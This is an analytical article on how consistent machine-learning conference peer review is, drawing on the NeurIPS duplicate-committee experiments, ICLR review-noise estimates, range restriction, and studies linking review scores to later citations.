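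The two sets of committees also disagreed about which papers to flag for an ethics review. One set flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were in both groups. That overlap of about 13% is nearly the same as for orals and spotlights. Ethics flags are warnings, while orals and spotlights are honors, but both go to few papers and have vague criteria.

### Why the committees split

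The 2021 figures depend on how one counts the 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues counted each as rejected by both committees. This is reasonable, since authors mostly withdraw papers when the reviews are bad, but neither committee had decided on them. Leaving them out raises the share of split decisions from 23.0% to 26.6% and lowers kappa from 0.35 to 0.31. The chance that a second committee would accept a rejected paper rises from 14.9% to 18.0%, while the figure for accepted papers stays the same. The 2014 analysis left out the few papers that did not complete the process, so the 2021 figures without withdrawn papers are probably the better comparison, and they still show no clear change from 2014.

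Authors also treated the two committees differently. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented only on that copy. This may be why committees accepted fewer of the duplicated papers than of the rest, 22.7% against 25.8%. It probably caused few of the split decisions, because the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers. One favorable committee was normally enough for acceptance, so both committees must have rejected nearly all of the 50. Authors who replied to both committees but put more work into one reply may have had a larger effect, but nobody can measure it.

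The rule for accepting split papers gives some idea of what the committees disagreed about. The conference took any paper that one committee had accepted unless the other had found a "fatal flaw". The chairs' example was an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The chairs turned down only four of the 203 split papers on these grounds, including one that the other committee had wanted as a spotlight. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. One committee had rejected each of the other 197 without identifying a fatal flaw.

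A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a paper is fatally flawed. When only one committee accepted a paper, the other had usually rejected it for a lesser fault or because the committee didn't think the work was important enough. The numbers don't measure how many of the papers accepted by both committees had fatal flaws that everyone missed.

After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they thought. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers, but from both committees for only 18. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In their comments, respondents described committees that valued a contribution differently, and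 cases where one committee had noticed closely related earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Respondents may be more diligent than people who did not answer, so these shares are only a rough guide.

If two decisions also count as agreeing when an area chair had marked one as movable toward the other, the share of splits falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. This shows that many disagreements were mild, but the 16.0% can't be compared with the 35.1% expected by chance, because random committees would also disagree less often under the looser rule. On 24 papers, about one split in eight, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions. Calling those papers borderline does not explain the disagreement.

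### Published articles, submitted again

People who doubt peer review often cite an older experiment alongside these two. Lorig, for example, called it the classic demonstration that reviewing is inaccurate. In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published psychology articles from prestigious American departments and resubmitted each one to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. They used invented names and affiliations such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential".

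Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized an article. The journals reviewed the other nine as new work and rejected eight of them, in many cases for "serious methodological flaws".

The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary published with the article, Armstrong (1982) noted that accepting one article in nine is not significantly different from their usual rate. If the journals had given each paper a random 20% chance of acceptance, they would have accepted one or none of the nine about 44% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a lottery, but also with reviewing that is better than a lottery, because nine articles are too few to tell. With a kappa of 0.17, the average that Bornmann and colleagues found, a journal that accepts a fifth of its submissions would accept about a third of its previously accepted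 papers again, and it would accept one or none of nine about 14% of the time.

With a kappa as high as at NeurIPS, Peters and Ceci's result would occur only about 3% of the time, which suggests that something besides ordinary inconsistency contributed to it. The invented names are the obvious candidate, because these journals told reviewers who the authors were. Both NeurIPS experiments changed only the committee, but Peters and Ceci changed the reviewers and the names at the same time, so their design cannot separate ordinary inconsistency from prejudice against unknown institutions.

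Armstrong thought prejudice was the best explanation. The one accepted article listed an author with an ordinary-sounding name at the University of North Dakota. Armstrong asked nine colleagues which of the six institutions used in the study was the most prestigious, and eight picked North Dakota. But the journals rejected another article submitted from the same university. Armstrong suggested repeating the study at journals that hide authors' names, which would help show whether the cause was chance or bias.

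The study lacked a control group, which could have been articles that the same journals had already rejected, resubmitted under the same invented names. Without one, the study can only measure how often journals confirm their acceptances, not whether they are better at rejecting. Outsiders cannot check the study either, because Peters and Ceci had promised some journals confidentiality and did not disclose which articles they had used.

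Armstrong reported that none of the referees' stated reasons for rejection was that the findings were no longer new, which would have been a fair reason. They said the work was bad. Either they were wrong, or the first referees had missed flaws in articles that the journals went on to publish.

### Since 2021

No machine learning conference seems to have published another experiment with two human committees since 2021, although NeurIPS now receives more than twice as many submissions as it did then. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal to redesign conference reviewing, still begins its argument with the 2014 and 2021 results. Researchers have turned to simulations instead. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used public ICLR scores to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers per committee, the simulated disagreement matched the 23.0% that NeurIPS measured in 2021.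 The match is encouraging for the method, but it does not show how consistent committees are now.

*APRES* (2026) copied the design of the NeurIPS experiments but used language models as the committees. Each model rated a set of papers, the top quarter counted as accepted, and *APRES* compared the models' decisions. The models disagreed less often than the human committees had. This measures only reliability, and it has the weakness that Cortes and Lawrence described with their committees that count references. Models trained on similar text may share preferences, and would then agree with one another whether or not they had picked the better papers.

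## What public scores reveal about the noise

Running a second committee takes a lot of work, but researchers can learn much of the same from the differences among the several reviews each paper already gets. If reviewers of the same paper disagree widely while the average scores of different papers lie close together, a new set of reviewers would often reach a different decision. Researchers mostly make this estimate with data from ICLR, because it publishes the scores of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

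### Splitting a score into parts

Cortes and Lawrence had about 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014. They wrote the score that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the judgment that all reviewers of the paper share, called its quality. The term $b_j$ is the reviewer's leniency, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's own opinion of that particular paper. Nobody can observe the three parts directly, but $f_i$ makes scores for the same paper similar, and $b_j$ makes one reviewer's scores for different papers similar. Most reviewers had four papers, which gave enough overlap to tell the parts apart. The best-fitting variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion.

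Leniency is therefore a small part of the problem, and the program chairs could correct for it by subtracting each reviewer's estimated offset. After this correction, about half of the variation in scores, 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), is opinion that the paper's other reviewers do not share.

Cortes and Lawrence then simulated a conference with these variances. Two committees of three reviewers scored the same papers, and each committee accepted the 23% with the highest average scores. The second committee accepted about 62% of the papers that the first accepted. The table below applies the same model to committees of other sizes.

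| Reviewers per committee | Correlation between the committees' average scores | Expected accept precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 78% |

Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before. Going from three reviewers to five in 2014 would have taken about 3,400 more reviews and gained about seven points.

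The real committees confirmed only about half of each other's acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence attributed the shortfall from their simulation to the small number of accepted papers in the experiment and to the discussions that the simulation left out. The scores suggest that their model also overstated how much reviewers agree. It predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the average scores of two committees of three reviewers, but the real correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence took 0.55 as confirmation because they compared it with 0.50, the model's correlation between two single reviewers. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three would imply a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer.

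The most likely reason is that reviewers of a paper discussed it with one another. The model attributes any similarity among their scores to the paper's quality, including similarity that came from the discussion. A second committee would judge the same paper without being influenced by that discussion.

### Review noise as a single number

Researchers who work with public scores usually don't know which reviews came from the same person, so they can't separate leniency from opinion. They measure the two together as the review noise $n$, which is the variance among reviews of one paper divided by the variance between papers. For NeurIPS 2014 it is (0.24 + 1.27)/1.28, or about 1.2.

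If quality varies between papers with variance $V$, then reviews of one paper scatter around its quality with variance $nV$. Two reviews have only the quality in common, so their correlation is

$$\frac{V}{V + nV} = \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

Putting this correlation into the earlier formula for averaging several reviewers gives the reliability of the average of $k$ reviews:

$$\frac{k}{k+n}.$$

In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimated the two noise levels in the next table from the first scores that reviewers posted for ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2027.

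| | $n$ = 2.73 (2023) | $n$ = 4.21 (2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviews | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Reliability of the average of 3 reviews | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Reliability of the average of 4 reviews | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Reliability of the average of 6 reviews | 0.69 | 0.59 |

At the 2027 noise level, a conference needs six reviews per paper to get the reliability that four gave it in 2023.

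Rating scales complicate the estimate because reviewers must choose from a fixed set of ratings. Statisticians usually assume that a reviewer's impression can fall anywhere on a continuous line and that each rating covers a band of that line. They then estimate the edges of the bands together with the noise. The correlations of 0.27 and 0.19 are between the underlying impressions. The correlations between the recorded ratings are slightly lower, at 0.245 and 0.156.

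### Final scores at ICLR, 2017 to 2025

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), by David Tran and colleagues, was the first study to follow ICLR's scores over several years. It measured agreement between reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, alpha fell from 0.56 in 2017 to 0.39 in 2020, and the simulated chance that a second committee would confirm an acceptance fell from 75% to 66%. These declines don't clearly show that the conference became more arbitrary as it grew, because ICLR switched to a four-point scale in 2020, and Tran and colleagues did not check their simulation against the NeurIPS 2014 experiment.

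*The Review Lottery*, by the independent researcher Feilian Huang, covers 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from ICLR 2017 to 2025. Huang first estimated that differences between papers accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year, which corresponds to a noise of 0.7 to 1.7. Huang then fitted a second model to the conference's actual decisions to convert scores into acceptances and rejections. When Huang drew two sets of reviews for each paper, with as many reviewers as ICLR used, the decisions differed for 20% to 25% of papers.

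The simulation matched the NeurIPS 2021 result only with committees of three reviewers, but Huang found that papers at that conference typically had four. With four reviewers and withdrawn papers left out, simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees disagreed on 26.6%. The second simulated committee accepted 58% of the papers the first one accepted, whereas Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the real second committee accepted half.

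Part of the gap could come from area chairs, since the simulation gave them no judgment of their own. When Huang added random variation at that stage, simulated disagreement rose to 25.7%. Reviewing could also be much noisier, because the simulation still matched the NeurIPS result when only 20% of the variation belonged to the papers, a noise of 4. Huang calculated that if reviewers were the only source of variation, the real disagreement would fit a share for the papers of 13% to 28%, or a noise of 2.6 to 6.7. The estimate from ICLR's final scores for 2021 was above that range, at 38%. As with NeurIPS 2014, the reviewers had already discussed the papers, so their scores made a second committee look more predictable than it was.

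Huang found no robust trend in the noise. The share of score variation due to differences between papers fell by about a percentage point a year, which could easily be chance. With only nine yearly figures, Huang could have reliably detected only a trend about twice as steep or steeper, so a moderate rise in noise remains possible.

Simulated decisions did become less stable when Huang held committees at two reviewers throughout, with disagreement rising by 0.62 points a year among papers that received a decision. About two-thirds of this came from withdrawals, which grew from none in the 2017 records to 25% of papers in 2025. Authors mostly withdraw papers with poor scores, which any two committees would probably agree to reject. As authors withdraw more of these, borderline papers make up more of what remains, so the disagreement rate rises even if reviewers judge as before. When Huang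 put the withdrawn papers back, the increase fell to 0.21 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero.

### First-round scores, 2023 to 2027

Arbuzov and colleagues did find a rise. They fitted nearly the same model to the scores reviewers gave before authors had replied.

| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Reviews per paper | Noise in first-round scores | Noise in final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
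| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.75 | 2.73 | 1.31 |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.86 | 3.31 | 1.42 |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 1.34 |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.90 | 3.91 | not available |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.09 | 4.21 | not available |

The margin of error is about 0.2 either way for most years, so the rise over five years is far too large to be chance. There are no final scores for 2026 because, after a security incident, ICLR restored the ratings to what they were before discussion. The 2027 figures come from a snapshot taken on 6 November 2026, when discussion had just begun.

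Huang's estimates of the noise in final scores are almost identical to those of Arbuzov and colleagues, so the two do not contradict each other. Huang's figures for 2023 to 2025 convert to a noise of 1.30, 1.44 and 1.34. Their findings differ because the noise falls between the first scores and the last. In dated copies of the ICLR 2023 scores, it was 2.73 when the reviews came out, 2.22 two weeks later and 1.31 at the end. If discussion brings reviewers back to about the same level of agreement every year, final scores hide any change in their independent opinions.

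First-round scores are a better guide to what different reviewers would think, because the reviewers had less chance to influence one another. They also fit the NeurIPS experiments better. The 2014 correlation of 0.55 implies noise of about 2.5, and the 2021 correlation implies about 2.8 with four reviewers per committee, both close to the first-round figure for ICLR 2023. Some of the later agreement may come from authors correcting errors, but in simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, the accepted list got worse when reviewers converged without new information.

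Withdrawals also affect these estimates. Arbuzov and colleagues included withdrawn papers when their ratings were on record, as Huang did when estimating noise. Excluding these papers would have raised the 2025 figure from 3.58 to 5.08, because the remaining papers are more alike.

### Fewer clear accepts

Noise can rise because reviewers disagree more or because papers become harder to tell apart. ICLR kept the same review form and scale from 2023 to 2025, so Arbuzov and colleagues could compare the two causes. The variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, while the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. If the variance between papers had stayed at its 2023 level, noise would have gone down.

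Almost all of the change was in the high scores. On ICLR's scale at the time, an 8 meant a clear accept, and 5 and 6 were just below and just above the acceptance threshold. The 8s fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of ratings, and the share of papers averaging 6 or more fell from 21% to 13%. Ratings of 1 and 3 stayed at just under a third of all ratings, and about a quarter of papers averaged 4 or less in every year.

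The ratings can't show why high scores became rarer. New submissions may have been mostly middling, which would have made outstanding papers a smaller share of the total. Reviewers may also have grown reluctant to give an 8. Arbuzov and colleagues thought the steady number of low ratings was weak evidence against reviewers simply becoming harsher. The decline appeared among both confident and unconfident reviewers.

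For each year, they simulated a conference that accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average first-round scores. They defined a paper's quality as the part of its score that reviewers share, so a top-tenth paper is one that would rank in the top tenth if very many reviewers scored it. The simulated conference rejected one in eight such papers in 2023 and one in four in 2027.

Quality in this sense includes any prejudice that reviewers share, so in the simulation, rejecting a paper that nearly all of them undervalue counts as correct. The one-in-four figure is therefore the chance that a paper most reviewers would admire is rejected because of the few reviewers it happened to get. Real decisions also involve rebuttals and area chairs, though first-round scores have a large influence on them. In 2024 and 2025, ICLR accepted three-quarters of the papers with the highest first-round averages.

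Most of the jump in 2027 came from two changes in how ICLR collected scores. Papers in the snapshot had 3.1 reviews on average, down from 3.9, and reviewers had four ratings to choose from instead of six. The rest came from more noise, which alone would have raised the risk of rejection for top-tenth papers from 17% in the 2026 simulation to about 18.5%.

With three reviews on a four-point scale, many papers end up with the same average. In the simulation, 21% of papers averaged exactly 2.33, for instance from two 2s and a 3, and only 17% averaged more. To accept 32%, the conference had to take about 70% of the tied papers, which the simulation chose at random. An area chair would choose by reading the reviews, but the scores would not help. Even if reviewers made no errors, ties on this scale would keep the simulated conference from picking more than 77.5% of the right papers.

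ICLR's only earlier use of a four-point scale, in 2020, had a similar effect. Huang found that 23.7% of papers that year received the same score from all their reviewers, compared with 5% to 13% in other years. Much of that agreement came from reviewers having so few scores to choose from.

Restoring the old number of reviews would not help much. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that it would take about 33,000 more reviews for 2027 and raise the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%. Tran and colleagues had also found that increasing committees from two reviewers to five improved how often decisions repeated by only 3%.

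### The messy middle

The models so far assume that reviewers are equally noisy about every paper. Another idea is that conferences reliably recognize the best and worst papers and choose roughly at random among the rest, which researchers call the messy middle. The term comes from Price (2014), *The NIPS Experiment*, a guest blog post that prompted much of the public reaction to the NeurIPS 2014 result. (NIPS was the conference's abbreviation until 2018.) Price assumed that each committee had accepted only 22.5% of the papers, and so estimated that 57% of acceptances would change in a rerun, rather than about half.

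Price gave three examples of mixtures of clear and random decisions that would lead two committees to disagree on about a quarter of the papers.

| Clear accepts | Clear rejects | Random |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| 7% | none | 93% |
| 6% | 25% | 69% |

In the first row, reviewers can recognize bad papers but can't tell which of the others are good. In the second, they recognize a few excellent papers but can't tell a bad paper from an average one. Both fit the experiment, so we can't tell from the number of split decisions whether reviewers are better at identifying bad papers or excellent ones.

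Price also described the model in which every paper has a true score and reviewers' scores scatter around it, and credited the idea to the computer scientist Jacob Abernethy. The 2014 result was consistent with reviewers' scores for a paper varying one to four times as widely as true scores vary between papers. Review noise is the ratio of the variances, which are the squares of these spreads, so it could be anywhere from 1 to 16.

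*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), by Nihar Shah and colleagues, measured the messy middle with real reviews. They ranked papers by average score, removed some from the top and bottom, and looked at pairs of remaining papers that the same two reviewers had read. The remaining band counted as messy if the two reviewers put the papers in the same order no more than 51% of the time. In 2015, the widest such band covered 45% of papers, between the top 15% and the bottom 40%. In 2016, it was the highest-scoring 30%, where reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better about as often as they would by chance.

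That is weak evidence that committees are poor at identifying good papers, because the method could not have found the opposite. Shah and colleagues only considered bands that included papers on both sides of the acceptance line, and NeurIPS accepted 23.7% of submissions that year, so a band made up entirely of weak papers could never qualify. They also used the same scores to choose the bands and to measure agreement, which lowers agreement within any band. The improvement from 2015 to 2016 is uncertain as well, because a band could qualify with as few as 100 comparisons, which leaves a margin of error of about ten points around the agreement rate.

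They also tested how stable each decision was by redrawing every paper's reviewers 1,000 times from the people who had actually reviewed it, allowing repeats, and accepting the top 23.7% each time. Many rejected papers and many orals got the same result nearly every time, while a notable share of posters changed sides often. The orals' stability is partly a product of the test, because redrawing from reviewers who all liked a paper can't produce one who didn't. In 2021, a second NeurIPS committee with different reviewers accepted only about half of the papers that the first had picked for orals or spotlights.

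The simulation of ICLR 2027 suggests that decisions are uncertain for strong papers as well as middling ones. A paper's chance of acceptance rose smoothly with its quality, but from the 38th percentile of quality to the 99th, every paper's expected average rating was within one standard deviation of the acceptance line. Most of the papers with a secure outcome were therefore weak. The simulated reviewers were equally noisy about all papers, so this pattern comes from combining noisy scores with a low acceptance rate. The conference was right about 81% of the papers it rejected and 59% of those it accepted, compared with 68% and 32% for random choice. Corrected for chance, the two results are the same, with a kappa of 0.39.

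The ICLR 2027 ratings can also be used to test whether real reviewers are equally noisy about all papers. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated the noise separately for each step on the four-point scale. It was 3.26 for telling the lowest rating from the rest and 3.46 for telling the highest from the rest, but 4.35 for the step between 2 and 3, which is closest to the acceptance line. Reviewers therefore agreed more about the extremes than about the middle, and almost as much about the best papers as about the worst.

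Among the 36,469 papers with exactly three reviews, 764 got the lowest rating from all three reviewers, compared with 632 in the fitted model. Only two got the highest rating from all three, as the model predicted. Reviewers therefore agreed on the worst papers somewhat more than evenly spread noise would explain. But the excess is about 130 papers, or 0.4% of the total, and the model slightly underestimates unanimous scores in general.

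## Later citations of accepted and rejected work

Agreement between committees cannot show whether conferences pick the better papers, so researchers have also counted citations several years later. Cortes and Lawrence based their conclusion that review identifies poor papers better than good ones on such a follow-up, not on their experiment with duplicate committees.

### NeurIPS 2014, seven years later

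Cortes and Lawrence used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, to look up the 414 papers presented at the conference. They searched for the 1,264 rejected papers by looking for similar titles with the same contact author, and found 680, or 54%. Journals and other conferences had published 427 of these. Another 177 were only on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review, and 76 were PDFs elsewhere on the web.

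The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence accepted 72 of the rejected papers, the statistics and AI conference AISTATS accepted 57, ICML accepted 33, and later editions of NeurIPS accepted 15. At least 246, about a fifth of all the rejected papers, appeared in one of nine venues that Cortes and Lawrence considered top-tier. Deadlines influenced where the papers went, since AAAI's fell six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions and AISTATS's about a month after.

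Cortes and Lawrence then compared each paper's ratings, corrected for each reviewer's leniency, with the logarithm of its citation count. The margins below are standard errors.

| Rating | Papers | Correlation with log citations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 414 accepted | 0.051 ± 0.049 |
| Potential impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 ± 0.049 |
| Reviewer confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 ± 0.048 |
| Overall score | 680 rejected | 0.22 ± 0.038 |

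Among accepted papers, the overall score, which counts most toward acceptance, was nearly useless for predicting citations. Among rejected papers it had some value, but its correlation with log citations was 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The difference between the two correlations is unlikely to be due to chance, since a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the true values were equal.

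The question about potential impact predicted citations better than the overall score did, even though it allowed only two answers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own judgment, which isn't meant to measure the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations. Confidence seems to depend partly on the paper, because the two committees' average confidence had a correlation of 0.39 in the 2014 experiment. The popularity of a paper's subject could also explain the link between confidence and citations, since more reviewers know a popular subject well and more researchers can cite papers on it.

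Some rejected papers collected hundreds or thousands of citations, and only two accepted papers had more than the most cited rejected one. Rejecting that paper may have been a mistake, but one case is weak evidence of how often committees miss such work. The paper may also have improved between the rejected version and the one people cite.

Cortes and Lawrence did not report a correlation for all the papers combined. In a combined plot, the link between scores and citations looks strong, partly because accepted papers came out earlier and had the publicity of NeurIPS. Analyzing accepted and rejected papers separately removes most of that effect, but it also distorts the correlations.

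### What selection does to a correlation

Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and this narrow range weakens the correlation between their scores and later citations. The same effect, called range restriction, makes agreement between reviewers look low among papers of similar quality. The correlation can therefore be weak even if reviewers judge strong papers as accurately as weak ones.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, describe a test the psychologist Thorndike developed to predict which applicants would finish pilot training. The correlation between test scores and success was 0.64 across all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. The test had not become any worse, but anyone who saw only the selected group would have thought it nearly worthless.

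Psychologists have a standard formula for the size of this effect. Let $r$ be the correlation across everyone, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation of scores overall. The correlation within the group is then

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that a conference accepts the top quarter of papers. The spread of scores is then 0.49 times the overall spread among accepted papers and 0.73 times among rejected ones. Suppose also that scores and log citations have a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and that each extra point of score predicts the same increase in log citations everywhere on the scale. Reviewers are then equally good at judging strong and weak papers.

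| | Spread of scores ($u$) | Predicted correlation | Found at NeurIPS 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Rejected papers | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The formula predicts a gap of 0.07, and Cortes and Lawrence found 0.17, so range restriction explains about two-fifths of the asymmetry. It might explain the whole asymmetry, because the observed correlations are uncertain. The value of 0.30 fits the rejected papers exactly, but the best single value for both groups is about 0.25, which predicts 0.13 for accepted papers and 0.19 for rejected ones. Chance would produce a mismatch as large as the observed one about 7% of the time. The NeurIPS data therefore suggest a real weakness in judging strong papers, but they don't establish one.

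The calculation also assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that outcomes scatter equally widely at every score, according to *Direct Selection*, a chapter on correcting for this effect. For Thorndike's pilots, the formula would have predicted a correlation of 0.34 among the selected applicants, well above the real 0.18, possibly because the outcome was simply pass or fail.

Le and Schmidt (2006) point out that the formula is meant for selection based only on the score. At NeurIPS, however, area chairs could overrule the reviewers. The effect on the prediction depends on whether the area chairs knew something useful that the scores left out.

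If the area chairs' departures from the scores had nothing to do with later citations, the correlations for accepted and rejected papers should have been more alike. If the chairs' ranking of papers had a correlation of 0.9 with the average scores, for example, some low-scoring papers would get in and some high-scoring ones would not, which would widen the range of scores among accepted papers. The predicted correlations would then be 0.19 for accepted papers and 0.24 for rejected ones, and range restriction would explain less of the real gap.

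But suppose the area chairs could also recognize promising papers that the reviewers had underrated. A paper with mediocre scores would then be accepted only if an area chair saw something in it, so it would tend to be better than its scores suggested. This would weaken the link between scores and citations, particularly among accepted papers. If the area chairs' ranking had a correlation of 0.9 with the scores and 0.40 with log citations, the predicted correlations between scores and log citations would be 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.17 for rejected ones, close to what Cortes and Lawrence found. The asymmetry would then be a sign of good decisions. But this would require the area chairs' own contribution to be about as informative as the reviewers' average score, which nobody has shown.

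Cortes and Lawrence could not trace 584 rejected papers, many of which were presumably weak papers that their authors abandoned. If these papers had low scores and would have had few citations, leaving them out lowered the correlation between scores and citations among rejected papers. Revisions would also have lowered it, because the reviewers scored an earlier version. With complete data, the gap in correlation between rejected and accepted papers might have been wider.

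### Larger samples from machine learning

A sample of 414 accepted papers is too small to detect a weak correlation. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.051 runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, so the finding of "no correlation" doesn't rule out a weak positive one.

Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) studied far more papers in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*. They compared average review scores with the logarithm of citations per month for accepted papers with at least one citation. At NeurIPS, with more than 2,000 papers each year, the correlation was 0.085 in both 2021 and 2022 and 0.103 in 2023. At ICLR, it was 0.148 across 4,920 papers from 2018 to 2023, and between 0.12 and 0.19 in each year.

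These correlations are tiny, but with so many papers they are clearly above zero. The 2014 result is consistent with them, since 0.09 is less than one standard error above 0.051. So scores carry some information about citations among accepted papers, at least on average.

Correcting for range restriction gives an estimate of the correlation across all submissions, and RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* has the formula. If each conference had accepted its top quarter by score, ICLR's correlation of 0.148 among accepted papers would correspond to about 0.29 across all submissions, and the NeurIPS correlations to between 0.17 and 0.21. ICLR's weak correlation among accepted papers is therefore about what one would see if scores and citations had the same moderate relationship at every score level. The NeurIPS correlations are somewhat weaker than that.

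Differences in field size may hide part of the correlation, since NeurIPS and ICLR cover many subjects. When Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation rose in some fields and disappeared in others.

Studies that include ICLR's rejected papers find a stronger relationship. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran and colleagues reported a rank correlation between scores and citations of 0.582 for 2017 and 0.471 for 2020. These values are probably so high because they include the citation gap between accepted and rejected papers, which comes partly from the publicity of acceptance. The 2020 papers had had only months to collect citations when the study came out, and ICLR had just changed its rating scale and lowered its acceptance rate, so the fall doesn't show that reviewers had become worse judges.

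*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) analyzed accepted and rejected papers separately for ICLR 2017 to 2019. Rejected papers with higher scores tended to be cited more, as at NeurIPS 2014, and many rejected papers were highly cited. *Are reviewer scores consistent with citations?*, another study of ICLR, found that papers whose reviewers disagreed more tended to be cited more, and that reviewers of rejected papers were more confident than reviewers of accepted ones. Confidence may predict citations among accepted papers, as Cortes and Lawrence found, but an area chair shouldn't treat it as a general sign of merit.

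### What authors know that reviewers do not

An experiment at ICML 2023 suggests that some people can predict citations from a paper alone, despite the weak correlations found elsewhere. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors who had submitted several papers to rank them by quality, just after the deadline and before any reviews. They collected rankings from 1,342 researchers covering 2,592 submissions, and could count citations for 1,527 of those papers over the 16 months from July 2023 to November 2024.

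Su and colleagues then compared each author's best and worst papers, as judged by the author's ranking or by the reviewers' scores. This partly controls for subject, because one person's papers tend to be in the same area. The table shows average citations.

| Papers sorted by | Accepted, higher | Accepted, lower | Rejected, higher | Rejected, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
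| Review score after rebuttal | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Review score before rebuttal | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Among both accepted and rejected ICML submissions, the papers that authors ranked highest got about twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest. Both differences were statistically significant, but none of the differences based on review scores were.

The pattern in the review scores is the opposite of the one at NeurIPS 2014. Among accepted papers, those with higher final scores had 45% more citations, but among rejected papers the difference was only 9%. Neither gap is statistically significant, so the result doesn't refute or support Cortes and Lawrence. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not bother to distinguish carefully between papers they consider below the threshold.

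A single highly cited paper can also distort an average of raw citation counts. The most cited paper in the study had 979 citations, and its authors had ranked it first. Its average score after the rebuttal was 5, lower than the scores of its authors' other submissions, and ICML accepted it only as a poster. With 280 authors in the comparison of accepted papers, that one paper raised the average of the low-scoring group by about 3.5 citations. Cortes and Lawrence avoided this problem by using logarithms.

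ICML rejected 7 of the 22 papers that later got more than 150 citations. Authors had ranked 17 of the 22 first among their own submissions, while 14 had the highest final review score among an author's submissions. A difference of three papers is weak evidence that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do, and the averages provide stronger evidence.

Authors know more than reviewers about how a project went, and a quarter of the papers were on arXiv before the submission deadline, so some authors may have seen how readers reacted. Authors might also promote their favorites more. Su and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. The difference in citations remained when they excluded self-citations, and authors had posted their highest- and lowest-ranked papers only four days apart on average. Either way, information that could help predict citations existed when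 the reviewers were writing, and much of it wasn't reflected in their scores.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured disruptiveness, which is meant to capture whether a paper changes the direction of later work rather than how often it is cited. Among ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, the correlation between average review score and disruptiveness was within 0.005 of zero. Average disruptiveness was nearly the same for the 8,586 accepted papers (0.760) and the 13,716 rejected papers (0.762) in the comparison. A slightly larger share of the rejected papers was in the top tenth for disruptiveness, 10.3% against 9.5%.

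Taken at face value, this means that ICLR reviewers were no better at rejecting undisruptive papers than at accepting disruptive ones. But if disruptiveness is hard to calculate reliably for papers a few years old, the correlation would be near zero even if the reviewers were perfect.

### The most cited papers in medicine

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62 of them. Of the rejected manuscripts, other journals eventually published 757, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

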